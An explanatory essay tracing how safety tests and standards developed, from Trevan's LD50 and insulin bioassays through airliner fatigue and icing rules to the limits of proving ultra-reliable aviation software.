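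The LD50, the dose expected to kill half the animals, is a better measure than a dose near either end of the curve. Although the number of deaths varies most at the LD50, the curve is steep there, so a small change in dose makes a large difference to the number of deaths. Near the ends, the curve is almost flat. The target does not have to be exactly half. With cocaine, the error was smallest at 40% deaths and almost the same anywhere from 20% to 60%.

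Trevan also showed how little a small test could establish. He took two doses, one that would kill 25% of mice in the long run and one that would kill 75%. If a laboratory gives each dose to five mice, the weaker dose will kill more mice than the stronger one in about one experiment in fifty, and the two will kill the same number in about one in seventeen.

The sensitivity of mice to insulin could also change. Trevan's whole stock once needed 54% more of the same sample to produce the same effect, and he could not find out why. The curve kept its shape but shifted. He therefore gave the batch under test to 30 mice and the standard to another 30, so that both results would reflect the mice's condition that day. He analysed 455 of these comparisons, which took about 27,000 mice. His theory predicted a standard deviation of 12.45% for a single comparison, and the observed average across twelve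 batches was 12.65%. By averaging about 20 comparisons, a laboratory could reduce the error to less than 3%.

Trevan insisted that nobody should drop an odd result without clear evidence of a mistake. Instead, the laboratory should repeat the test until the odd result made little difference to the average. Unlike retesting a bad batch until it passes, this method uses every result.

His work fits the account in which tests and standards improve each other. Two laboratories used the same standard, their disagreement exposed a weak test, and one of the laboratories developed a better test. The pressure to improve the test came from a commercial embarrassment, not from deaths.

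### Straight lines and relative potency

In 1928 Trevan began plotting deaths against the logarithm of the dose, as the Danish physiologist August Krogh had suggested. On this scale, different preparations of a drug gave curves of similar shape, a constant horizontal distance apart. In 1934 Chester Bliss, an entomologist who studied insecticides, introduced a way to turn the curves into straight lines. His paper *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve* (1935) gave the full calculation. In 1948 the statisticians Finney and Stevens gave John Gaddum a share of the credit for the method.

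It assumes that the logarithm of the dose each animal can just withstand follows a normal distribution. The percentage killed then corresponds to a number of standard deviations above or below the average. Adding 5, which avoids negative numbers, gives the "probit". A dose that kills 50% has a probit of 5, one that kills 84% has a probit of 6, and one that kills 16% has a probit of 4. Trevan's smoothed curve for cocaine gives these values:

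| Dose (mg per 20 g mouse) | Log₁₀ of dose | Killed | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.52 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | −0.40 | 16% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | 54% | 5.1 |
| 0.6 | −0.22 | 79% | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | −0.15 | 90% | 6.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | 96.5% | 6.8 |

The percentages climb steeply and then level off, while the probits rise by roughly 1 for every 0.1 on the log scale, nearly a straight line. A laboratory can fit that line to the results at every dose, giving more weight to those near the middle, and calculate the line's uncertainty. Doses near the ends are less informative. If the slope is known and every animal receives the one dose being estimated, estimating the dose that kills 95% takes nearly three times as many animals as estimating the LD50 equally well.

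Straight lines make it easy to compare a batch with a standard. Suppose the standard solution produces the effect in half the animals at 1.00 millilitre and in 84% at 1.26 millilitres. The new batch does so at 0.79 and 1.00 millilitres. In logarithms, the standard's two points are at 0 and 0.1 and the batch's are at −0.1 and 0. The lines are parallel, with a horizontal gap of 0.1, so

relative potency = 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26

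One millilitre of the batch has the same effect as 1.26 millilitres of the standard, so if the standard contains 100 units per millilitre, the batch contains 126. The formula works because a batch with R times as much active ingredient produces the same effect at 1/R of the dose, and dividing a dose by R lowers its logarithm by log R, which moves the line to the left by that amount. If the animals need 54% more of both solutions the next day, both lines move to the right by 0.19 and the gap is still 0.1.

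If the lines are not parallel, the ratio depends on where along them the laboratory measures, so no single number describes the batch. This can happen when the sample and the standard contain different active substances. Digitalis, a heart drug made from foxglove, contains several active substances in varying proportions, and Trevan found that different methods of testing it gave different results.

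### What a collaborative trial adds

In a collaborative trial, an organiser sends the same material to several laboratories and compares their results. A 1932 trial with aconite, a plant poison, showed that colonies of mice differed significantly in susceptibility. Gaddum says this confirmed the need to test every sample directly against a standard.

An invented example shows how to separate the spread within laboratories from the spread between them. Five laboratories each test the same sample four times, without a shared standard, and report its strength as a percentage of the value on the label. Their averages are 92, 97, 101, 104 and 111. Repeated tests in the same laboratory have a variance of 36. The variance of the five averages is 51.5, but some of this is ordinary scatter that four tests have not averaged out:

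variance between laboratories = 51.5 − 36/4 = 42.5

Now each laboratory tests a shared standard alongside the sample and reports the ratio of the two results. The variance within laboratories doubles to 72, because each ratio depends on two groups of animals. The laboratories' averages are 95, 99, 101, 103 and 107. These have a variance of 20, so the variance between laboratories is 20 − 72/4 = 2.

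| | Without the standard | With the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within laboratories | 36 | 72 |
| Variance between laboratories | 42.5 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of one test | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Standard deviation of one laboratory's average of 20 tests | 6.7 | 2.4 |

Using the standard doubles the number of animals and hardly improves a single test. It becomes useful when a laboratory repeats the test, because repetition reduces the scatter within the laboratory but cannot correct a bias that affects every test there. Without a trial, the organiser would not know whether to ask laboratories to use more animals or a better method.

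The World Health Organization (WHO) took over the League's work after the Second World War. Scientists still set the value of a new standard by collaborative study. According to a document from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), 26 participants in 15 countries tested the same freeze-dried material in a study of infliximab, an antibody used to treat rheumatoid arthritis. The participants included regulators, universities and drug companies. The study led to an agreed value of 500 international units per ampoule, which is a convention, like Toronto's choice of 8.

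WHO has over 450 biological standards, and the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, now prepares more than 95% of them. In the year to September 2025 it sent more than 110,000 vials or ampoules to 81 countries, according to its *100 years of protecting patients through biological standards for medicines*. Scientists were slow to adopt the standards. *Applying the science of measurement to biology* quotes 1976 letters to two medical journals in which the president of the International Union of Immunological Societies complained that the standards' value was not yet generally accepted.

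### How the LD50 outgrew its purpose

Trevan wanted a reliable way to compare medicines that chemists could not purify. Regulators later adopted the LD50 to classify all kinds of chemicals by how poisonous they were. *A statistical evaluation of the effects of gender differences* reports that the test became a routine requirement in several regulatory systems and originally used up to 100 animals per substance.

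This use left out half of Trevan's method. When a laboratory tests a batch of insulin, it tests the standard at the same time. The LD50 of a new pesticide is a number of milligrams per kilogram of body weight, with no standard alongside it, so differences between colonies and laboratories remain in the result. Trevan had warned that anyone using a new test should assume the median dose would vary. *John William Trevan's Concept on Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)* (Sadasivan, Katsumi and colleagues, 2021) notes that critics of animal testing attacked the LD50 for poor reproducibility. It also argues that one number cannot describe how a chemical's effects change with dose.

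The OECD included the test in its first chemical test guidelines, on 12 May 1981, as Guideline 401. On the same day its members agreed to accept each other's data from tests that followed the guidelines, which gave companies a strong reason to use it. The guideline called for 30 animals until 1987, when the OECD reduced the number to 20. The OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines* (2001) describes the original as scientifically sound but says it was designed without real consideration of how to avoid unnecessary suffering. Public pressure over animal welfare kept growing, and experts began to look for a replacement.

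Researchers found three alternatives to the LD50 test, partly because regulators needed less information than it provided. To label a chemical, a regulator has to place it in a hazard class, and the boundaries between classes are at LD50s of 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram. Chemicals with LD50s of 700 and 1,000 belong in the same class, so the precision that mattered for insulin is mostly unnecessary for labelling.

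The fixed dose procedure, which the OECD adopted in 1992, uses the four boundary values as doses. According to CCAC, Canada's council on animal care, a laboratory treats one animal at a time until a dose causes clear signs of poisoning, so it does not have to aim for deaths. The acute toxic class method, from 1996, gives the same doses to three animals at a time, and the number of deaths determines whether the laboratory stops, repeats the dose or moves to another.

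In the up-and-down procedure, the laboratory doses one animal at a time, lowering the next dose if the animal dies and raising it if the animal survives. The doses soon cluster around the LD50, where Trevan had shown that each animal provides the most information. The procedure uses 4 to 15 animals, compared with 50 to 80 mice for older methods, according to *Improved up-and-down procedure for acute toxicity measurement with reliable LD50*. But it can take several weeks, because the laboratory has to wait for each result.

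The OECD removed Guideline 401 on evidence that tests with fewer animals could answer the regulators' question, not that its results were wrong. Researchers had compared results from the up-and-down procedure with those of the conventional test, and in 2001 an American expert panel reviewed a revised version of the procedure. ICCVAM, the US committee that evaluates alternatives to animal tests, then recommended in its *Overview and Recommendations* that the revised procedure replace the conventional test. The OECD had meanwhile asked its members why they needed data on acute poisoning, and experts revised all three alternative methods to meet those needs. Questions about mixtures and possible legal problems delayed the work.

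The OECD adopted the revised methods on 17 December 2001 and deleted Guideline 401 exactly a year later, more than ten years after it approved the first alternative. Countries no longer had to accept results from tests that began after the deletion, so a company that kept using the old method risked having to test again. The up-and-down procedure still produces an LD50, but with far fewer animals.

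## How did aircraft accidents turn into engineering tests?

Engineers who test an airliner may wait years to learn whether the test was adequate, because the evidence comes from aircraft in service. Insulin laboratories, by comparison, could check their results against a shared powder within days. Metal fatigue and ice both brought down airliners whose makers had met the requirements of the time. In each case, engineers had to work out what the old test had missed before regulators could write a better one.

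### The Comet

Metal that easily carries a load once may break after carrying it thousands of times. Each loading lengthens a small crack, until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load. Engineers had known about this kind of failure, called fatigue, since the 1830s, mostly from machinery and railways.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a greater difference between the pressure inside and outside. Engineers call this difference P, and in the Comet it was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual. The cabin stretched slightly on every climb and relaxed on every descent, so each flight was one cycle of loading.

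British rules required a cabin to survive 1⅓ times its working pressure (P) without permanent deformation and 2P without breaking. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland designed for 2½P and tested two sections of cabin to 2P. The company believed that a cabin which survived 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue at P. The Air Registration Board, which wrote the requirements, agreed.

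From mid-1952 specialists began to doubt this. A military committee drafted a fatigue test for pressure cabins that October, and in June 1953 the Board proposed one with 15,000 loadings. De Havilland took the front section from its earlier pressure tests and loaded it to P about 16,000 more times. The skin failed at the corner of a window after about 18,000 loadings in all. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

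On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause and considered fatigue mainly in the wings. De Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The two aircraft had made only 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights.

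Ten days later Arnold Hall, the director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided to test a complete cabin. His engineers put the cabin of G-ALYU, a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights, in a tank. They filled the cabin and the tank with water, then pumped more into the cabin to raise the pressure. If they had used air, a burst would have been as violent as a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would split gently and the engineers could see where the split began. They also bent the wings to imitate gusts, and about every 1,000 cycles they raised the pressure to 1⅓P.

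The cabin failed at a corner of an escape hatch after about 1,830 cycles in the tank. The inquiry's report gives the total, including flights, as 3,060 in the text and 3,057 in the captions. Either figure is less than a fifth of the number of cycles de Havilland's section had survived. The engineers then fixed strain gauges near a similar corner and estimated that the stress at its edge was 43,000 pounds per square inch at normal pressure. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but as an average over two or three inches of skin. The metal's breaking strength was about 65,000.

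An Italian fishing boat later trawled up a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside an opening for a radio aerial. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* (2017) points out that the Elba failure began at the aerial opening and the tank failure at the hatch, not at the square passenger windows often blamed for the crashes, though the corners of all these openings had the same weakness.

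Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced, because he thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a typical life. Farnborough replied that the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress can differ by a factor of at least nine, and those of the three Comets differed by a factor of just over three. Tye could not suggest another cause, and the court accepted fatigue.

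### Why the first test misled

The estimate of 43,000 seemed to contradict de Havilland's test. At 2P the stress at the corner would have been 86,000, far above the breaking strength, yet the section had survived. The court's advisers explained that the metal at the corner had stretched instead of breaking.

A simplified calculation shows what this did to the later fatigue test. Suppose the metal starts to stretch permanently at 45,000 pounds per square inch, roughly the minimum in its specification, and that the stress cannot rise any further. At 2P the corner then carries 45,000 instead of 86,000. When the pressure falls, the skin around it springs back to its original size and squeezes the stretched corner. A minus sign means that the metal is in compression:

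stress after the pressure is released = 45,000 − 86,000 = −41,000

stress the next time the cabin reaches P = −41,000 + 43,000 = 2,000

Fatigue cracks grow mainly when metal is under tension. On each flight, the tensile stress at the corner would reach 43,000 in a new cabin but only 2,000 in the test section. The same calculation gives about 31,000 for G-ALYU, which had never gone above 1⅓P. Real metal doesn't follow this calculation exactly, and the court called the effect only a partial explanation.

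De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that earlier loading might lengthen the section's life, but thought the margin was large enough to cover it. The court considered that reasonable given what people knew then. Unlike a real cabin, the section also had a stiff bulkhead across its open end, close to the windows.

Later work at Farnborough found another source of error in the tests. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, describe a tank test of a third Comet, G-ALYR, with pressure but no wing loads. G-ALYR lasted about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU before its first failure, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. They concluded that the usual simplifications in fatigue tests tend to overestimate an aircraft's life in service. The same design had therefore given about 3,000, 6,000 or 18,000 cycles, depending on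 how the engineers treated it.

Britain revised its requirements on 1 July 1956. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the fatigue test now had to use a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". The Board had already said that it would want at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. Britain was already moving toward a fatigue test before anyone died, but the accidents showed that the rule also had to cover the specimen's history, because the Comet might well have passed a test that specified only the number of cycles.

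### Safe-life and fail-safe

The Comet was a safe-life design, which means that engineers estimate how many flights a part can safely make, and the airline repairs or replaces it before then. The estimate needs a large allowance for variation between aircraft. De Havilland's test specimen lasted 18,000 flights. If lives can differ by a factor of nine and that specimen was the strongest possible, the weakest Comet would have lasted 18,000 ÷ 9 = 2,000 flights. Both aircraft that crashed failed before reaching even that cautious limit.

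Safe-life design also assumes that a part is sound when new. But an American F-111 military jet failed after 105 flight hours because a crack had grown from a flaw in a forging (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010, *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety, Including a Compendium of Selected Structural Accidents*).

Boeing and other manufacturers turned to fail-safe design, in which several parts share the load so that if one breaks, the others can carry it. American rules let a manufacturer show either that a structure was fail-safe or that it would stay free of fatigue cracks throughout its service life.

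On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707-300 cargo aircraft was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, when the right half of its horizontal tail came off. All six people on board died. Boeing had tested the tail of the earlier 707-100 and shown that it could survive the loss of the upper attachment. The tail of the 707-300 was larger and had an extra attachment, but Boeing considered the designs similar enough to rely on analysis instead of repeating the test, and the FAA accepted this.

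The most important change was a steel plate that Boeing added to stiffen the new tail. Because the plate resisted bending, it put more load on the fasteners of the rear spar, the main beam at the back of the tail. A crack started at the eleventh fastener hole, outboard of the attachment Boeing had analysed. After the crash, engineers cut the same part of another 707-300 tail, and the spar broke at about the load the Lusaka aircraft had been carrying.

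According to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*, about 7,200 flights passed between the first crack and the final failure. For about 3,500 of those flights the crack was spreading across an exposed surface, so inspecting that spot every 1,000 flights would have given at least three chances to find it. When airlines inspected the other 707-300s, they found cracks in the same area in 38 of 521. The investigators listed shortcomings in design assessment, certification and inspection as contributing factors.

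### Damage tolerance

A fail-safe structure protects people only until a second part breaks, so inspectors have to find the first failure before then. In damage-tolerant design, engineers therefore assume that a crack exists, calculate how fast it will grow, and schedule inspections to find it before the structure becomes too weak.

They could do this because of fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks grow. A standard formula from the 1960s is

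growth per cycle = C × (ΔK)ᵐ

where C and m are constants that engineers measure for each metal. ΔK describes how severely each cycle loads the tip of the crack, and it rises in proportion to the stress and to the square root of the crack's length. If m is 3, doubling the stress makes the crack grow eight times as fast, and so does making the crack four times as long. This is why a crack can spend most of its life too small to see and then spread quickly.

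G-ALYR shows how this determines inspection intervals. Atkinson and his co-workers first saw one crack at 5,248 cycles, when it was 0.2 inches long, and judged it close to catastrophic at 6,042. Inspections every 250 cycles would have given three chances to find it in the 794 cycles between. But cracks grew about four times as fast in G-ALYU, which also carried wing loads. At that rate the crack would have become dangerous in about 200 cycles, and inspections every 250 cycles might have missed it. Engineers therefore need accurate loads to calculate a safe inspection interval.

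The FAA first required damage-tolerance evaluations for new designs on 1 December 1978, less than 19 months after the Lusaka crash. It had begun reviewing its fatigue rules on 18 November 1976, six months before the crash, because of advances in the field, though many people regard the crash as the final catalyst. As with the 1962 drug amendments, much of the technical argument was complete before the accident. Engineers still use safe-life design for parts that inspectors cannot usefully check, such as landing gear.

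### Many small cracks

On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of the upper cabin tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the aircraft. It had made nearly 90,000 flights.

The FAA had certified the 737 as fail-safe in 1967. Tiffany and his co-authors show how Boeing tested the fuselage by driving a blade into it and confirming that the crack stopped. According to Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company, Boeing also had an extra inspection programme for ageing 737s that covered the Aloha aircraft. The blade test, however, imitated one large cut in otherwise sound metal. In the Aloha aircraft, small cracks had grown from many rivet holes along the same joint. Each was hard to find and fairly harmless alone, but together they left too little metal to stop a tear once some of them joined. Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage.

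In 1993 the FAA proposed requiring manufacturers to show that such damage would not occur within an aircraft's planned service life, and it adopted the requirement for new designs in 1998 (Federal Register, 1998). The requirement did not cover aircraft already flying, and in December 1999 the FAA asked an advisory committee to propose rules for them. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program*, the final rule issued in 2010, requires manufacturers to set a "limit of validity" for each type, meaning the number of flights or flying hours up to which the engineering evidence supports its maintenance programme.

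This limit applies to the evidence as well as to the aircraft. For example, if a manufacturer has shown that the maintenance programme works up to 75,000 flights, an airline may not assume that it works at 76,000. Werfelman (2011) reports that manufacturers had between 18 months and five years to do the work, and airlines then had two and a half to six years. In 2015 the FAA asked for advice on revising the fatigue rules again, partly to cover structures that combine metal with composite materials. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (2020) delivered its recommendations five years later.

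### Which clouds should a wing survive?

Some clouds contain drops of water that stay liquid below freezing and turn to ice when an aircraft hits them. The ice changes the shape of the wing, which reduces lift and increases drag. A manufacturer cannot test an aircraft in every possible cloud, so a regulator has to decide which conditions the tests must cover.

During the 1940s NACA flew instrumented aircraft into icing clouds. The crews measured the temperature and exposed rotating cylinders of different widths to the cloud. Small drops tend to follow the air around a wide cylinder but hit a narrow one, so the researchers could compare the ice on each to work out the average drop size and the amount of water in the cloud. In 1949 NACA published recommended values of these quantities for designers, and American regulators later based their icing requirements on them.

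These conditions, now in Appendix C of the rules, cover average drop sizes of up to 40 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) in layered clouds and 50 in heaped clouds. They let manufacturers spray a known mist in a wind tunnel or look for matching clouds, and they let regulators judge every aircraft against the same weather. But a cloud within the average limits can still contain a small number of much larger drops, and the conditions did not include freezing drizzle or freezing rain.

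On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72 twin-propeller airliner, was circling near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land in Chicago. It was flying through freezing drizzle, in which drops can be several hundred microns across. Ice formed a ridge behind the inflatable rubber strips that de-ice the front of the wing. The ridge disturbed the airflow over the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft, and they moved suddenly without the pilots' command. The aircraft rolled over and crashed, killing all 68 people on board.

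Drop size matters because a drop's inertia, relative to the drag that pulls it along with the air, rises roughly with the square of its diameter. A 200-micron drop therefore resists being swept around the wing about 100 times as strongly as a 20-micron one. The small drops that reach the wing hit near its front edge, where the rubber strips are. Large drops also hit further back, and some of their water runs backwards before it freezes.

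ATR fitted wider strips, and the FAA told crews to leave such conditions as soon as they recognised them. Changing the test for future aircraft took twenty years.

The first step was to measure the drops in freezing drizzle and rain. In the late 1990s, American and Canadian research aircraft flew through these conditions with optical instruments that could size individual drops. The conditions are uncommon and dangerous, so collecting the data was slow. Engineers also needed to reproduce the conditions on the ground, but icing tunnels were better at making small drops than large ones, which splash and break up.

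The second step was a working group. In 1996 the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FAA revise its icing requirements. The FAA passed the recommendations to its advisory committee, whose members come mainly from industry, and asked it to define a set of icing conditions that included large drops. The committee also had to devise requirements for showing that an aircraft could either fly in those conditions without restriction or survive long enough to leave them.

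The FAA proposed a rule in June 2010, took comments, and issued the final rule, *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase*, on 4 November 2014. European regulators followed in March 2015, according to *Research on Airworthiness Requirements of Supercooled Large Drop Icing Protection for Aircraft* (Hu, 2016).

According to ISHN's *FAA revises icing standards for new transport airplanes*, the large-drop requirements apply to aircraft with a take-off weight below 60,000 pounds, or with controls that link the pilot's lever directly to the moving surface. The ATR 72 fits both descriptions, but the rule covers only certification projects that began after it took effect. The emergency measures had probably also reduced the pressure to hurry, since they dealt with the aircraft that had crashed.

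### Birds and the limits of realism

People who revise a test after an accident tend to make it more like real service. John Downer, who studies how experts judge technology, asks how closely a test can match real service. In *Epistemological Chicken*, he describes a test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. The test requires one four-pound bird, or an eight-pound bird for a very large engine, then eight birds of one and a half pounds in quick succession, and then sixteen of three ounces. The engine fails if it catches fire, if blade fragments burst through the casing, or if the operator cannot shut it down afterwards.

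A bird-strike test has to be repeatable, so that different engines face the same challenge, and realistic, so that the result applies to flight. These aims conflict because real birds differ in shape, density and bone even when they weigh the same, and an engine in service may meet them at any angle and in any number. The more of this variety engineers reproduce, the less repeatable the test becomes, but if they fix every condition, it may no longer represent what happens in the air. A full test can also wreck an expensive engine, so a manufacturer cannot average out the variation as Trevan did with his mice.

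Engineers who design artificial birds reply that a real bird is not especially representative either, since a test with one duck shows only the effect of that duck. The official test has to represent strikes by every species, so they want a projectile that loads the engine as a typical bird of that weight would. A bird behaves much like a liquid at these speeds, so a gelatine block with the right mass, density and shape can produce that load. The impure insulin powder worked as a standard for the same reason.

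This is a good way to choose what to fire, but it doesn't determine how heavy the birds should be or how many to fire. Engineers can only work that out from records of actual strikes. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 came down on the Hudson River after both engines sucked in Canada geese, many of which weigh more than the four-pound bird used in the engines' certification test.

### How long the changes took

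Rules followed the Comet and Lusaka accidents within three years, and in both cases regulators had begun work before the crash. After Aloha and Roselawn, the rules took about two decades, and researchers still had much to learn about how small cracks join up and how large drops cause icing. The state of the science probably explains much of the difference. The later rules also went through long consultations, and the one for ageing aircraft imposed costs on airlines already flying them.

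| Hazard | Triggering event | New science | Rule | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue in pressure cabins | Comet accidents, 1954 | Tank test of a whole cabin; overloading a specimen can hide fatigue | Britain, 1956: fatigue test on an unused, complete cabin | 2 |
| Undetected cracks in fail-safe structures | Lusaka, 1977 | Calculating how fast cracks grow | United States, 1978: damage-tolerance evaluation and inspections | 1½ |
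| Widespread fatigue damage | Aloha, 1988 | How many small cracks join up | United States, 2010: limit of validity | 22 |
| Icing from large drops | Roselawn, 1994 | Flight measurements in freezing drizzle and rain | United States, 2014: new icing conditions | 20 |

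## What happens when the required safety level cannot be shown by testing?

The tank test of the Comet's cabin simulated years of flying in weeks. Such tests work when wear causes a failure and engineers can speed up the wear. But regulators also have to judge the risk of failures that should almost never happen, such as an automatic control system putting an airliner into a dive. No manufacturer can run a test long enough to measure how often these occur.

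### One in a billion

The FAA sorts possible failures of aircraft systems by their effects. A catastrophic failure would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, and such failures must be "extremely improbable", meaning that none is expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. When engineers put a number on this, they use about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

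The number comes from Concorde. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers, British officials in the 1960s started from the rate of severe accidents at the time, about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they wanted system faults on Concorde to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible failure proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

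10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the 10⁻⁹ figure another way. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they fly about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failures, then each failure must have a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour for none to be expected over the fleet's lifetime.

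Manufacturers now sell thousands of some aircraft types. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 375 million hours in total, and a failure with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has a 31% chance of happening at least once. The FAA has kept the 10⁻⁹ figure because airline safety in service remains acceptable. It adds that the figure is not a target for accident rates, and that a calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

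### Three billion hours

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate λ. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a system with a rate of λ would survive it only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/λ

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years. If one failure occurred during testing, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

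The 737 MAX 10 flew 2,000 hours before approval without a catastrophic failure. By the same formula, that excludes only catastrophic failure rates above about one in 670 hours. Flight tests can show how an aircraft handles and whether its systems work, but evidence about very rare failures has to come from elsewhere.

### Testing the parts

For hardware, much of it comes from testing parts. To show that a unit fails less than once in 100,000 hours, a manufacturer needs 300,000 hours of failure-free running, which 100 units on a test bench can complete in about four months. If two such units do the same job and fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

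10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the target. Engineers do the same for a whole system with a fault tree, which starts from the catastrophe and works back to every combination of failures that could cause it.

The multiplication is valid only if the units are independent. Suppose one failure in a thousand also disables the other unit, perhaps because both use the same power supply. The joint rate is then at least 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸, ten times the target. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes, including faults that could spread between equipment installed close together.

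A backup may also have failed weeks earlier without anyone noticing. One method the FAA accepts is to check the backup often enough that its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks stays below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours.

### Why this does not work for software

Software does not wear out. A programming mistake is there from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, so two copies of the same program fail together when given the same input. In 1993 two papers argued that no available method could show that complex software met the aviation target.

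One possible solution was to have separate teams write different versions of a program and take the majority answer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through an example with three versions that each give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their mistakes are independent, two versions will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent mistakes would produce.

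Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so teams working separately tend to write versions that fail on the same inputs. Testing cannot show how often this happens in very reliable software. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it.

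Engineers had also hoped to predict reliability from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix mistakes. The mistakes that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a military-style command and control system. After the 40th failure, testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure, and after the 130th, for 70 times. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six experimental programs to the reliability that aviation requires, and found that the last mistake that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

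A long run without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

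Good reasons to trust the program before testing, such as the developer's record, would help. But if all ten earlier projects met the target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, chance of meeting it, which leaves an 8% chance of missing it. In practice, nobody could be sure that the first ten had met it either. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence helps a little but cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

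One suggestion is to design systems so that nobody has to rely on safety claims that testing cannot support. Under British guidance for nuclear plants, for example, operators could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 uses, so a plant that needed more protection also had to have a separate system.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they wrote that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts were whether the simulation was realistic and whether the checking program could recognise a wrong answer. Requirements had become stricter in the meantime. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in 10 million uses, and the one for a newer design no more than once in a billion.

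### Judging how the software was written

The FAA had already accepted that it could not require manufacturers to quantify the errors left in software. *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 1988) says that it is "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing, and refers manufacturers to DO-178. RTCA first published this standard in 1982 and revised it in 1985, 1992 and 2011. Regulators recognised the latest version, DO-178C, in 2013 (Holloway, *Explicate '78*, 2015).

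DO-178 sets a number of objectives for each of its five software levels. Rushby gives the figures for the 1992 version:

| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |
| None | No limit | E | None |

Developers must write plans and detailed requirements, review their work, and keep records linking each requirement to the code and tests. At the higher levels, people outside the development team must do more of the checking.

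Level A also requires a demanding form of test coverage. Suppose the software may raise the spoilers, the panels on the wings that help an aircraft stop, only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. The tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes three tests, one with both conditions met, one with only the first met, and one with only the second met. With ten conditions joined this way, 11 tests are enough, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. Rushby notes two other benefits. Developers must derive the tests from the written requirements, so they have to write the requirements in detail, and any code that the tests never reach stands out.

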